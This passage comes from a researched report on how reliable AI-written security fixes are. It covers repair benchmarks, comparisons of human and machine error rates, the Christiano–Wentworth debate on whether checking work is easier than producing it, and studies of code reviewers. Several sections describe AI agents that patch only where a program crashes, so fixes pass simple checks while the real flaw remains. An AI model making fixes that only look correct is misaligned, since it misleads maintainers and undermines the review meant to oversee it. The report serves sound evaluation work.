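1Password updated its account in October but kept the 26 per cent figure. It described the constraints as ones developers plausibly face, such as default settings, limited budgets and mistaken advice. It also acknowledged that they may have limited what the tools could do, and suggested testing whether stronger verification would change the results. The study is still useful for understanding how complex fixes go wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often typical fixes are wrong.

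### What stricter checking finds

In September, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) published *PATCHBENCH*, a benchmark that does not rely on AI graders. Their funding included gifts from OpenAI. They first tried an existing set of 300 repair tasks, on which OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash 97.3 per cent of the time. They suspected for two reasons that this score was too high.

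The first was that models may have reproduced fixes from their training data, since the 300 tasks use real vulnerabilities whose fixes are public. Across three agents, about a quarter of the generated fixes were nearly identical to the original developers' own.

They also found that agents tended to patch wherever the program crashed. In 92 of the tasks, the developers' fix was outside every function listed in the crash report, yet 64 per cent of Codex's fixes for those tasks changed a listed function and still stopped the crash. In mruby, a version of the Ruby language, the compiler sometimes packed a function's arguments incorrectly, which later crashed the part that runs the program. The agent added a check where the crash occurred, but similar code could still crash elsewhere, and some programs would now silently use the wrong arguments.

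To build harder tasks, Shen and colleagues kept only vulnerabilities whose fix was not where the program crashed. They moved each one into the newest version of the project that could still contain it, then renamed variables and rearranged the surrounding code so that the old patch no longer fitted. They also wrote or trimmed a reference fix by hand for each task. The final set had 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. With these changes, near-copies of the developers' fixes almost disappeared.

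The checks are also much stricter. For each vulnerability, a fuzzer looks for other inputs that trigger the same crash, and a fix must prevent the crash on all of them. The fuzzer also collects harmless inputs, and the repaired program must produce the same output on these as the reference version. The fix must also pass the project's own tests.

On average across 11 agents, 83.1 per cent of fixes stopped the original crash, but only 45.3 per cent of tasks passed every check. The success rate of the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 97.2 per cent on the original crash to 81.7 per cent on related crashes, and to 59.2 per cent once all the other checks were added. Sixty-seven tasks were not solved by any agent. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate by only about two percentage points.

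There is little sign that the checks were so strict that they rejected good fixes. The researchers read the 18 Codex fixes that had failed only the comparison of outputs, and all 18 were wrong. But about 7 per cent of the Codex fixes that passed every check still left part of the root cause in place.

These rates are probably higher than a project would see in everyday work, because the benchmark leaves out every bug whose fix is close to the crash. A project can't copy the benchmark's checks, because they compare each fix with a known correct one, which a maintainer who needs a machine fix doesn't have.

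### How often people's fixes are wrong

People write bad security fixes too, so a machine error rate means little without a human one for comparison. The best available figure comes from Trail of Bits, which audits clients' software and later checks whether their fixes worked. It found that developers' first fixes failed to fully resolve 283 (12.5 per cent) of 2,265 vulnerabilities from 236 audits between 2024 and 2026.

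Those developers were working on their own code from detailed reports and knew specialists would check the result. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because auditors sometimes pointed out mistakes informally before the formal review. Some of the developers may also have used AI.

The error rates of 12.5 per cent for human fixes and 20 per cent for Team Atlanta's best agent can't show which is more reliable, because the bugs, the working conditions and the kinds of error counted all differ. The human figure counts only fixes that failed to resolve the reported problem, while the largest group of wrong machine fixes in Team Atlanta's review had changed the program's normal behaviour. Counting the same kinds of error would probably bring the two rates closer.

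In one case, a person and an agent separately fixed the same bug. The bug was in freenginx, a web server that can run small pieces of Perl code, and it let Perl destroy a piece of code before the server had used it. Both fixes kept the code in memory longer, but they also introduced the same new crash, which happened when the server cleaned up after a request that had timed out. The agent's fix also left one vulnerable path open. Trail of Bits, whose engineer had directed the agent, accepts 1Password's criticism of that fix.

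Patch the Planet also has evidence on machine fixes that people have reviewed. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed changes in the project's first week. By mid-September, maintainers had decided on 186 and merged 126 of them, after asking for security-related revisions to 33. They explicitly rejected four on technical grounds. Most of the others they turned down had been overtaken by other work or didn't suit the project's policies.

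Trail of Bits then rechecked every merged fix that its engineers had written with AI. Among more than 130 fixes, it confirmed 21 regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. None broke a security protection. An engineer and a maintainer had reviewed each of these fixes, so all 21 are escaped errors, or up to one for every six fixes. There may be more, because each run of the company's search turned up new candidates. Nobody seems to have searched human-written fixes the same way, so it isn't clear whether this rate is unusually high.

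Large companies could supply much better figures. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases this summer, with models drafting fixes for most vulnerabilities and a developer reviewing the result. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) points out that Google didn't say in its account of the work how many of those fixes caused new problems.

### Rarer errors that are harder to catch

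Models have become much better at writing fixes. Meta (2025) cites an early Google system that repaired 15 per cent of the crashes in its own test set, while the best agents in PatchBench stop more than 97 per cent of the original crashes. PatchBench also ran a weaker and a stronger model from each of three companies in the same agent framework, so its results show what kinds of failure remain.

| Model | Tasks failed | Failures that replaying the original crash exposes | Failures that only stricter checks expose |
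|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 3.8% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.8% | 1.9% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 14.1% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.1% | 7.0% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 42.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.9% | 22.1% | 33.8% |

All percentages are shares of the 213 tasks. The stronger model in each pair fails less often, but its remaining failures are harder to catch by replaying the crash, the check that takes the least effort. Replaying exposes 23 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures but only 13 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's. Of the two Gemini models, the stronger one has more failures that the replay misses, because it stops many more crashes but doesn't always repair the cause. A project that relied on the replay would overestimate how much its fixes had improved. Some pairs compare models of different sizes, so the pairs aren't a pure test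 of progress over time.

So errors are becoming rarer and harder for simple automatic checks to catch. It is less clear whether experts also find them harder to spot, because none of these studies measured how many wrong fixes reviewers recognised from older and newer models. Team Atlanta's reviewers disagreed about only a handful of fixes, which suggests that experts with enough time could still tell correct fixes from wrong ones in early 2026. But by then they probably knew those 63 vulnerabilities much better than most maintainers know a new one.

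Current error rates are far too high to justify dropping human review on cost alone. In the earlier illustration of Monperrus's argument, an error rate of 2 per cent put the break-even cost of a missed error at $20,000. Atlantis got 16 per cent of its fixes wrong, even though it used several automatic checks and an AI judge. At that rate, the break-even cost falls to $2,500.

A falling error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer wrong fixes. Suppose a project receives 1,000 machine fixes one year, and 38 per cent of them are wrong. The next year the error rate falls to 20 per cent, but the project receives 2,300 fixes, an increase roughly in line with the growth of the CVE register in 2026. Wrong fixes then rise from 380 to 460, and reviewers have to find them among more than twice as many fixes.

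The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger ones are already in use. Those stronger models probably have lower error rates, but measuring them will require stricter checks than replaying the original crash, because the best agents in PatchBench already pass that check almost every time.

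## Whether judging a fix is easier than writing one

Reviewers could keep up with a faster and more skilled AI if checking a fix took much less work than writing it. Checking is clearly easier for some tasks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points out that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check, and that people can quickly tell whether a website works even if a team of engineers took years to build it. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) concludes that an unreliable AI system is acceptable when its answers are far easier to check than to produce.

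### Problems with checkable answers

Cook's example is factoring. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding those two factors from 8,633 takes some searching. If the factors are primes of 1,000 digits each, a computer can still check the multiplication in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take to solve, has a general version of this contrast. It counts a method as fast if the number of steps grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve fast. The class NP, which came up earlier in connection with debate, contains those where every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a program can check fast. This evidence is called a certificate. In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is "yes" exactly when

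∃*w*. *V*(*q*, *w*)

where *w* is the certificate and *V* is the checking program. If the question is whether 8,633 has a factor between 1 and 100, the number 89 is a certificate.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different classes, which would mean that some answers are fast to check but slow to find, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof would only cover problems whose answers are already easy to check, as the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. It couldn't show that answers to other problems are easy to check too.

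One commenter on Wentworth's post gives an example of an answer that is harder to check than to produce. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product would have great trouble confirming that it has exactly two prime factors. The person who multiplied them could resolve this by sharing the primes. How easy an answer is to check can therefore depend on what its author supplies with it.

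### One bad input or every input

Let *P*′ be the repaired program, and let Bad(*P*′, *x*) mean that the input *x* either lets an attacker do harm or makes the program do something it shouldn't. The two verdicts a reviewer can reach are then

- The fix is wrong: ∃*x*. Bad(*P*′, *x*)
- The fix is right: ∀*x*. ¬Bad(*P*′, *x*)

where ¬ means "not". The first claim has a certificate, since one input that still triggers the flaw proves it. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, relies on this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many of the bugs in a large body of code, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real.

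Tests can't settle the second claim, because even a file of just 1,000 bytes has more than 10^2400 possible contents.

No general procedure can settle the second claim for arbitrary programs either. Suppose a tool could always determine whether any input makes a given program write outside its own memory. For any program *Q*, we could build a new program that simulates *Q* safely and then, if *Q* finishes, writes outside its memory. The new program would write outside its memory exactly when *Q* finishes, so the tool could determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible, because a program could use such a tool to predict whether it would itself stop, then do the opposite. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

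Some individual fixes are still easy to judge despite these results. In the parser example, the repaired loop reads one character on each pass, so it must reach the end of the file and stop. This short argument covers every possible file, which no number of tests could do. A reviewer can follow it because the fix is simple and the necessary facts are easy to find.

### What automatic checks miss

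Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared automatic checks of fixes with expert reading in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*. They gave 178 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs to several repair agents, all using GPT-5.2, including Codex and their own agent, Kumushi. Kumushi ranks the functions most likely to contain the root cause before its model writes a fix. A fix passed the automatic checks if it stopped the original crash, passed the project's tests and stopped every related crash that a fuzzer found in 12 hours.

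The two agents did almost equally well on the checks, with 153 of Codex's fixes passing and 152 of Kumushi's. Graduate students with experience in security research then read all 305 fixes without knowing which agent had written them. Three students judged each fix, after reproducing the crash and working out its cause themselves. They concluded that 57 fixes (19 per cent) suppressed a symptom and left the underlying mistake in place. Codex wrote 34 of these and Kumushi 23. On the 144 bugs for which both agents had a passing fix, the students preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times.

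Wang and colleagues describe expert reading as usually reliable but labour-intensive. Their results don't fully establish its reliability, because they had no independent record of which fixes were right. Two readers agreed on whether a fix had reached the root cause 81 per cent of the time for Codex and 86 per cent for Kumushi, so they used majority votes. The readers could also consult the original developers' fix, which doesn't exist yet when a maintainer reviews a new one. At about 16 minutes per reading, an estimate they take from research published in 2014, three readings of 305 fixes would take 244 hours.

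### How much a reviewer has to understand

Mierczuk and colleagues doubt that judging a complex fix is much easier than writing it. In a passage Wheeler quotes from their 1Password study, they argue that a reviewer often needs at least as much understanding to be confident in such a fix as a programmer needs to write a good one. They expect reviewers to spend most of their time on fixes they end up rejecting.

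The argument has large consequences if it is right. Let *U* be the time it takes to understand the problem, *W* the time to write a fix after that and *R* the time to read someone else's. Writing a fix by hand takes *U* + *W*. If a machine fix is right with probability *q*, and the reviewer writes a new one whenever it is wrong, the average time is

*U* + *R* + (1 − *q*)*W*

Using the machine is quicker than writing the fix by hand only if *q*, the share of machine fixes that are clean, is greater than *R*/*W*, the reading time divided by the writing time. Suppose understanding the problem takes four hours, writing a fix one hour and reading one half an hour. A fix by hand then takes five hours, and using the machine takes about 5.2 at 1Password's 26 per cent rate of clean fixes. Even if every machine fix were right, the reviewer would need 4.5 hours to confirm each one. Better models would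 save very little of the reviewer's time unless they also made the problem quicker to understand.

1Password's cost figures can't show how often this happens. 1Password reports an average of $2.11 per attempt for one model and $2.81 for the other, but these amounts cover only generating a fix and validating it automatically, not confirming that the fix is right. The argument also applies mainly to accepting a fix, because a reviewer can reject one after finding a single fault.

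### A bounds check, a permission rule and a cipher

How much a reviewer needs to understand varies a lot between fixes. Suppose a program looks up entry *i* in a table without checking that the table has that many entries, and a fix adds the check. The reviewer needs to know how big the table is, whether *i* can be negative and what should happen when the check fails. These facts are usually nearby in the code. Wheeler says fixes confined to a few adjacent lines are relatively easy, and that AI can be especially good at them. Bounds checks were the most common type of successful repair in the Kumushi study, making up 85 of the 248 fixes that reached the root cause. 1Password's claim may hold here too, but it matters little because neither the writer nor the reviewer has much to learn.

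Some bounds checks only hide a mistake made elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe a bug in libsndfile, a library that reads audio files. Its decoder sets aside the first 4*c* bytes of each block, where *c* is the number of audio channels, and unpacks the rest in groups of 4*c*. In stereo, a block of 1,024 bytes leaves 1,016, which is exactly 127 groups of eight. If a malformed file declares a block of 1,020 bytes, four bytes are left over and the decoder runs past the end of its buffer. Kumushi's fix rejects such a file when the program reads its header. Codex worked out the same rule but dropped it, and instead added a check before each write in the decoding loop. A reviewer who read only the loop might well approve these checks, since they look sensible there.

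Permission rules are harder to judge because a program doesn't crash when it lets the wrong person in. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), a study of access control in web applications, describes a commerce platform where staff could update customers' details. The platform checked that the staff member was allowed to manage customers, but it searched for the account among all users, including administrators. A staff member could therefore change an administrator's email address, reset the password and take over the account.

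A fix that confirmed the sender was a member of staff would look like an access check but change nothing. Limiting the search to customers would close the hole, but it would also block any senior staff the company wants to be able to edit administrators' accounts this way. A reviewer can't tell from the code which policy the company intended.

The study tested detectors on near misses, which were real fixes that its researchers had altered so that they no longer restricted access. A direct audit of the code flagged 14 of 31, while Codex flagged 30. But Codex also objected to some of the real fixes, and it both cleared the real fix and flagged its near miss in only 23 cases. The security consultancy SRLabs considers business logic the riskiest gap in AI-written code, because often no person has explained what the code is meant to do. 1Password's claim seems right for these fixes. The change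 may be one line long, but most of the work is finding out who should be allowed to do what.

Cryptographic code can be even harder to judge than to write. As an invented example, suppose a messaging program encrypts each message *M* by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, *K*, which it makes from a secret key and a counter. The combining operation, ⊕, gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The program crashes when the connection drops partway through a message, so a fix abandons the message and restores the program's earlier state, including the counter. The crash no longer happens and later messages decrypt correctly, so the tests pass. But the next message uses the same counter value, and therefore the same *K*. An eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted messages to get

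(*M*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*M*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂

The secret stream has cancelled out. Anyone who knows or guesses part of one message can now read the matching part of the other.

A reviewer who didn't know that the counter must never repeat would have no reason to object. The same reviewer could write a safe program by calling an established encryption library, without ever touching the counter. A commenter on Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, explains that this happens because writers can stick to methods they understand, while reviewers have to deal with whatever the writer chose. Still, if someone intercepted two messages and recovered their text, even a reviewer with no training in cryptography would see that the fix was wrong.

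### Christiano and Wentworth

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, argued with Wentworth in the comments on Wentworth's first post. Wentworth had used the halting problem as a counterexample, because anyone can write a program that stops but no method can tell for every program whether it stops. Christiano replied that a reviewer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back. He also argued from everyday experience that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it.

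Wentworth answered that reviewing papers is easier only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano responded that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful.

Christiano accepted that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. A defender has to examine everything to find a flaw that an attacker has hidden in one place. But Christiano thought the principle that checking work is easier than producing it could be applied again, because AI systems can point out security problems in code and a correct claim of this kind is quite easy to confirm. Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that is still really hard to confirm after someone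 has pointed it out.

Wentworth thought that the lack of known cases proved little, because people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. Christiano disagreed because he thought researchers could look for vulnerabilities that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and could settle disputes by carrying out the attack. He had also looked at some entries in a contest for innocent-looking malicious C code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it.

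Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 with the example of a contractor who delivers a large amount of C code. The customer has to make sure the code does what they want and has no security holes. Wentworth thinks that buyers often can't judge what they receive because they don't know what to pay attention to, and that Christiano's view is almost certainly wrong.

Much of this disagreement is about which claim a reviewer has to settle. Christiano's argument is strongest when the reviewer has to show that some input makes the patched program behave badly, and Wentworth's is strongest when the reviewer has to show that no input does. The Linux vulnerability in the 1Password study supports Christiano on the first claim. The AI graders missed most copies of the off-by-one error, but flyingpenguin points out that once the researchers knew what to look for, they identified the copies by comparing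 each rewritten function with the corrected official version.

Accepting a fix requires the second claim, and Wentworth has the better case on that claim. A commenter asked Christiano how a cycle of finding and repairing faults would show that none were left, and got no answer. Christiano's test of carrying out the attack also works less well for permission rules, because people first have to agree on what counts as an attack.

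### Which fixes stay easy to judge

A fix can take great skill to find and still be easy to judge. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a compiler bug crashed the mruby interpreter. The compiler sometimes replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after setting the destination of a jump, so the jump landed in the middle of an instruction. Kumushi never found the cause and added a guard where the crash occurred. Codex wrote its own tool to decode the compiler's output, noticed that the jump was one byte off, and added the missing condition before the replacement.

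Codex's fix took more work to find, but it is arguably easier to judge. A reviewer can see from the decoded instructions that the jump lands in the wrong place before the change and in the right place after it. Other parts of the compiler that make similar replacements already check the same condition. A reviewer would have to consider everything else a misplaced jump might do before accepting Kumushi's guard.

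Fixes are easy to judge when they enforce a clear rule in one place and the reviewer can see why that covers every case. This can remain true as models improve, because a more capable model may find a simpler fix. In the Spring AI case, a reviewer of a character filter has to imagine every string an attacker might try, while a reviewer of the restricted component only has to examine what it allows. Fixes are harder to judge when they depend on facts scattered across the program, on an unwritten policy or on properties that ordinary output doesn't reveal.

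Authors, human or machine, can make many of these harder fixes checkable by supplying the right evidence.

| Fix | What passing tests leaves open | What the author could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds check | Whether the bad value came from a mistake elsewhere | The rule that failed, the place that should enforce it and a list of the code that relies on it |
| Permission rule | Who is supposed to have access | A table of who may do what, approved by a maintainer, with a test for each entry |
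| Cryptographic code | Whether a secret leaks even though the output is correct | A call to an established library, or a machine-checked proof of the required property |

A permission table can reduce an open-ended review to a finite set of tests. With four roles, ten kinds of request and three kinds of account, there are 120 combinations to test. This works only if access doesn't depend on anything else, such as the time of day. Somebody who knows the policy still has to approve the table.

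Proofs have a similar limit. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification take so little work that people can skip reading AI-generated code. But Wentworth notes that stating exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing it.

When the author writes the test also matters. Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard*, which describes repairing a vulnerability with no official fix, recommends writing the exploit test before the fix, so that the fix can't influence the test's design. The company requires the exploit to fail on the repaired version, with nothing changed except the fix. Passing this test is better evidence than passing one written afterwards, though it still isn't proof. The result can also go out of date, because Chainguard often has to repair several vulnerabilities in the same package, and the fixes can interfere with one another. The author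 would then need to rerun the tests for every earlier fix after adding a new one.

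## What reviewer expertise buys, and how far the findings extend

A reviewer has to notice when something is wrong with a fix, however much evidence comes with it. Projects would like an expert to do this, but an "expert" can be someone who has programmed for many years, knows a lot about security, or habitually looks for security problems. In several experiments that partly separate these qualities, years of experience mattered surprisingly little. Attention to security helped a lot, but mostly for people who already knew the kind of flaw they were looking at.

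### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience, to review a change to a Java program online. The change was about 140 lines long, added a feature for managing employees' holidays and contained one vulnerability. The researchers didn't tell the reviewers beforehand that the study was about security.

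Eighty participants saw a program with an SQL injection vulnerability. It inserted an employee number typed by the user directly into a database query, so an attacker could type text that the database would treat as part of the command. This attack is well known and explained in textbooks. The other 66 saw a version that accepted an amount without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from failing to check input and are simple to repair.

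After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Result | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Missing range check (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found at first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

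The warning helped almost half of those who had missed the SQL injection, so they evidently knew enough to recognise it but hadn't been looking for it. It helped only 7 of the 52 who had missed the range check. No group reread the code without a warning, so some of the improvement may come from the second reading.

Braz and colleagues then tested which participant characteristics predicted success at the first review. Years of professional experience didn't predict it, but people who reviewed code more often did better, as did those who said they actively thought about vulnerabilities while writing code. The participants were volunteers who reported these characteristics themselves, and 146 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of experience.

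### Asking for a security review

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested attention more directly by giving randomly assigned groups different instructions. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that let users register for a web service. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break quickly.

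One group got no special instructions. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security problems. Two more groups were told the same thing and also given a checklist. One checklist was general and had 22 questions, and the other had seven questions that all applied to this change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
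| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The one-sentence instruction raised the odds of finding a vulnerability about eightfold. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so this doesn't mean that eight times as many reviewers found each flaw. Across both flaws, reviewers without the instruction found 12 per cent of what they could have found, and those with it found 54 per cent, which is still a large gain.

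The checklists produced no significant improvement. More than half of the people with the short list missed the logged password, even though the researchers had tailored that list to the change. A few participants admitted that they ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. A larger experiment might have found a small benefit, at least for MD5.

Participants' explanations suggest that they missed the two flaws for different reasons. Instructed reviewers who missed the logged password mostly said they had overlooked it, and reviewers who spent longer on the code were more likely to find it. Those who missed MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge. One person with a checklist had considered the choice of MD5 and decided it was good, so a checklist can direct a reviewer to the right line without helping them recognize the flaw.

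Years of experience again made no significant difference, but specialist knowledge may well have. Two security engineers, with five and two years in the field, tried the task while Braz and colleagues were designing it, and each found both flaws. Two people are very little evidence, but fewer than two thirds of the instructed participants found even the easier flaw.

Outside experiments, reviewers seem to think about security less than they believe they do. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners what kinds of problem they look for in a review. Only nine mentioned security, but once the researchers raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. In the Chromium browser project, only about 1 per cent of reviewers' comments concerned possible security flaws. The flaws they missed tended to be specific to C++, such as buffer overflows,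 or to the software's own domain.

People reviewing a security fix already know to think about security, so the instructed groups probably better reflect how they would perform. Reminding them to consider security should therefore help much less than the eightfold gain suggests. However, a reviewer who knows about one vulnerability may check only that one, and neither experiment tested whether people reviewing a fix also look for new vulnerabilities it adds.

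### Skill or suspicion

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security flaws. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds, including SQL injection. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

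That last result makes every detection rate in this area harder to interpret, because one reviewer may catch more than another either by understanding the code better or by objecting more readily. In both experiments by Braz's group, every participant saw vulnerable code, so the experiments didn't measure how often the same people would have objected to sound code. Some of the eightfold gain could come from extra suspicion, which in fix review would also mean rejecting more good fixes.

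These studies show that years in the job are a poor measure of expertise, not that expertise is worthless. Someone can spend a decade building user interfaces without learning why MD5 is unsafe. The one uninstructed participant who spotted the logged password worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about sensitive data in logs. A project choosing reviewers would do better to ask what kinds of vulnerability they have dealt with, and how recently, than how long they have been programming.

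### Judging machine repairs with the answer in hand

Searching for an unknown flaw is a different job from judging a proposed repair. A study by Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, is closer to the second. They recruited 35 professional developers, with an average of 3.5 years of experience, to judge 189 repairs that eight automatic tools had made to Java programs. The bugs were ordinary ones, not chosen as vulnerabilities, and the tools were much cruder than today's models, including one that simply deleted any statement it flagged as suspect.

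Five developers judged whether each machine-written repair was equivalent to the original programmers' fix, and they could answer "I don't know". They could see the code, the failing tests and, most importantly, the original fix.

All five developers agreed on 118 of the 189 repairs (62 per cent), calling 95 wrong and 23 right. A majority agreed on 187 and judged 152 of them wrong. At least one developer had called the repair right in about 20 of those 152 cases. If a project had asked only that developer, it would have accepted a repair that most of the group rejected.

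Carelessness probably caused some of the disagreement. Le and colleagues emailed 11 people who had disagreed with a majority and asked them to look at the repair again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five changed their answer to match the majority. A second look by the same person may therefore catch some errors without extra expertise, although eight people are far too few to estimate how many.

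It is tempting to treat agreement as a sign of expertise, but another study shows the danger. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) had 27 undergraduates judge 174 machine repairs, again with the human fix in view. Three students judged each repair, and all three agreed on 88 per cent of them. Three people agree more easily than five, but this explains only part of the gap. If each person independently gave the group's usual answer with probability *p*, then

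- *p*⁵ = 0.62 for the professionals gives *p* ≈ 0.91
- *p*³ = 0.88 for the students gives *p* ≈ 0.96

The students still look more consistent than the professionals, but this doesn't make them better reviewers, because a student who accepted every repair would have agreed with the others nearly every time. The makers of the repair tools had already labelled all those repairs correct, and the students unanimously rejected only two.

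Researchers can also mislabel repairs when they have a reference fix available. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) used automatically generated tests to recheck 638 machine-generated repairs. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that the tests flagged 16 of the 257 repairs that people had labelled correct. Ten of these labels were human mistakes, about 4 per cent of the 257, and the other six flags were false alarms.

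People still did much better than the tests of the time. In Le's study, two test-generation tools together exposed 51 wrong repairs, about a third of those that most developers rejected. Wu and colleagues add that Le's reviewers weren't the programs' maintainers, so even a unanimous verdict couldn't reflect unwritten requirements.

All these results, like the Kumushi study's, depend on a reference fix, so they are hard to apply to a new vulnerability, which has none. Researchers often supply one even when they study security fixes. For example, *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) relied on four people with at least two years of experience in software security to compare each machine fix with the reference fix and score it on a five-point scale. A middling score was enough for the fix to count as workable. If five professionals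 who could see the reference fix disagreed on more than a third of Le's repairs, reviewers without one will probably disagree more.

### Reviewers and AI-written security fixes

Researchers could settle most of this by giving reviewers with different backgrounds a mix of right and wrong machine fixes for real vulnerabilities, then counting how often they accept wrong fixes and reject right ones. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment by late 2026. The graduate students in the Kumushi study and Team Atlanta's reviewers did judge machine security fixes that year, but both studies used the reviewers' verdicts to decide which fixes were right, so they can't show how often the reviewers were wrong.

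A study at the University of Trento should supply part of the answer. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), published in June, describes its design. The researchers plan to hire 60 freelance developers, most of whom won't be security specialists. After two practice tasks, each developer will try to repair four vulnerabilities in Python programs, two by hand and two with an AI assistant, with 30 minutes for each. The developers will be split into two groups, and each group will use the assistant on the tasks the other does by hand, so that differences in skill or difficulty don't distort the comparison.

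Participants can run a visible set of tests as often as they like. When a participant submits a fix, the researchers also run hidden tests, which attack the same vulnerability in other ways. A fix that passes the visible tests of the program's functions but fails any security test counts as a "fake fix". The researchers expect people with AI to finish sooner and submit more fake fixes.

They have already tried the design on eight PhD students, using GPT-4o mini as the assistant and a limit of 20 minutes per task. Each method produced 16 submissions. Two of the fixes made by hand were fake, and none of those made with AI were. Fully successful fixes numbered seven by hand and eight with AI. This runs against the hypothesis, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If the method made no difference and two fake fixes fell at random among the 32 submissions, both would fall among the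 16 manual ones with probability

(16 × 15) / (32 × 31) ≈ 0.24

or about one time in four.

The study tested how people repair code with AI, which differs from reviewing a finished fix. But the students said they understood little about the database systems and vulnerabilities involved, so they relied on the assistant and did little to verify its output. Many reviewers could soon be in the same position.

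Warnings may also work less well when the bad advice comes from an AI assistant. Biolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues (2025), who rigged a version of ChatGPT to recommend MD5 to 76 participants. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame participants' reliance on the assistant. In *Less is More*, a simple instruction nearly tripled the share of reviewers who objected to MD5. The tasks were different, so the assistant may not fully explain the gap in results. But a reviewer who learns about a fix from the model that wrote it is in a weaker position than one who reads the code without the model's explanation.

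Older research found the opposite attitude. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) cites user studies in which developers trusted human-written patches more than machine-written ones. In one of these, an eye-tracking study, participants preferred the human patches for their readability and style. Those were reasonable signs of quality when repair tools wrote clumsy code. Current models write tidy code whether or not it is correct, so developers' distrust of machine-written patches could decline faster than the number of errors in them.

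Some evidence also comes from real projects. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) collected 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to GitHub projects up to mid-2025. They used a program to scan the code for known patterns of weakness before and after each change. In 104 cases (15 per cent), the change introduced at least one new warning.

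The researchers report figures separately for each of five agents. In total, 51 of the 354 accepted changes had a new warning (14 per cent), compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13 per cent). If reviewers had been good at spotting these weaknesses, the rejected changes should have had warnings much more often. A warning isn't proof of a vulnerability, and reviewers may have correctly dismissed some. Maintainers also reject changes for other reasons, such as missing tests or a contributor who stops responding. Even so, the acceptance decisions did very little to filter out weaknesses that an automatic scan could detect.

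### When a fix is beyond most reviewers

Most of the experiments on reviewers used little or no AI and tested people on small problems they could probably have fixed themselves. Braz's group wrote code that participants could understand without seeing the rest of a program. But a fix to a network protocol may depend on facts in a dozen other files, or on a rule of cryptography that the reviewer doesn't know. Two plausible ways of extending the findings to such fixes lead to opposite conclusions.

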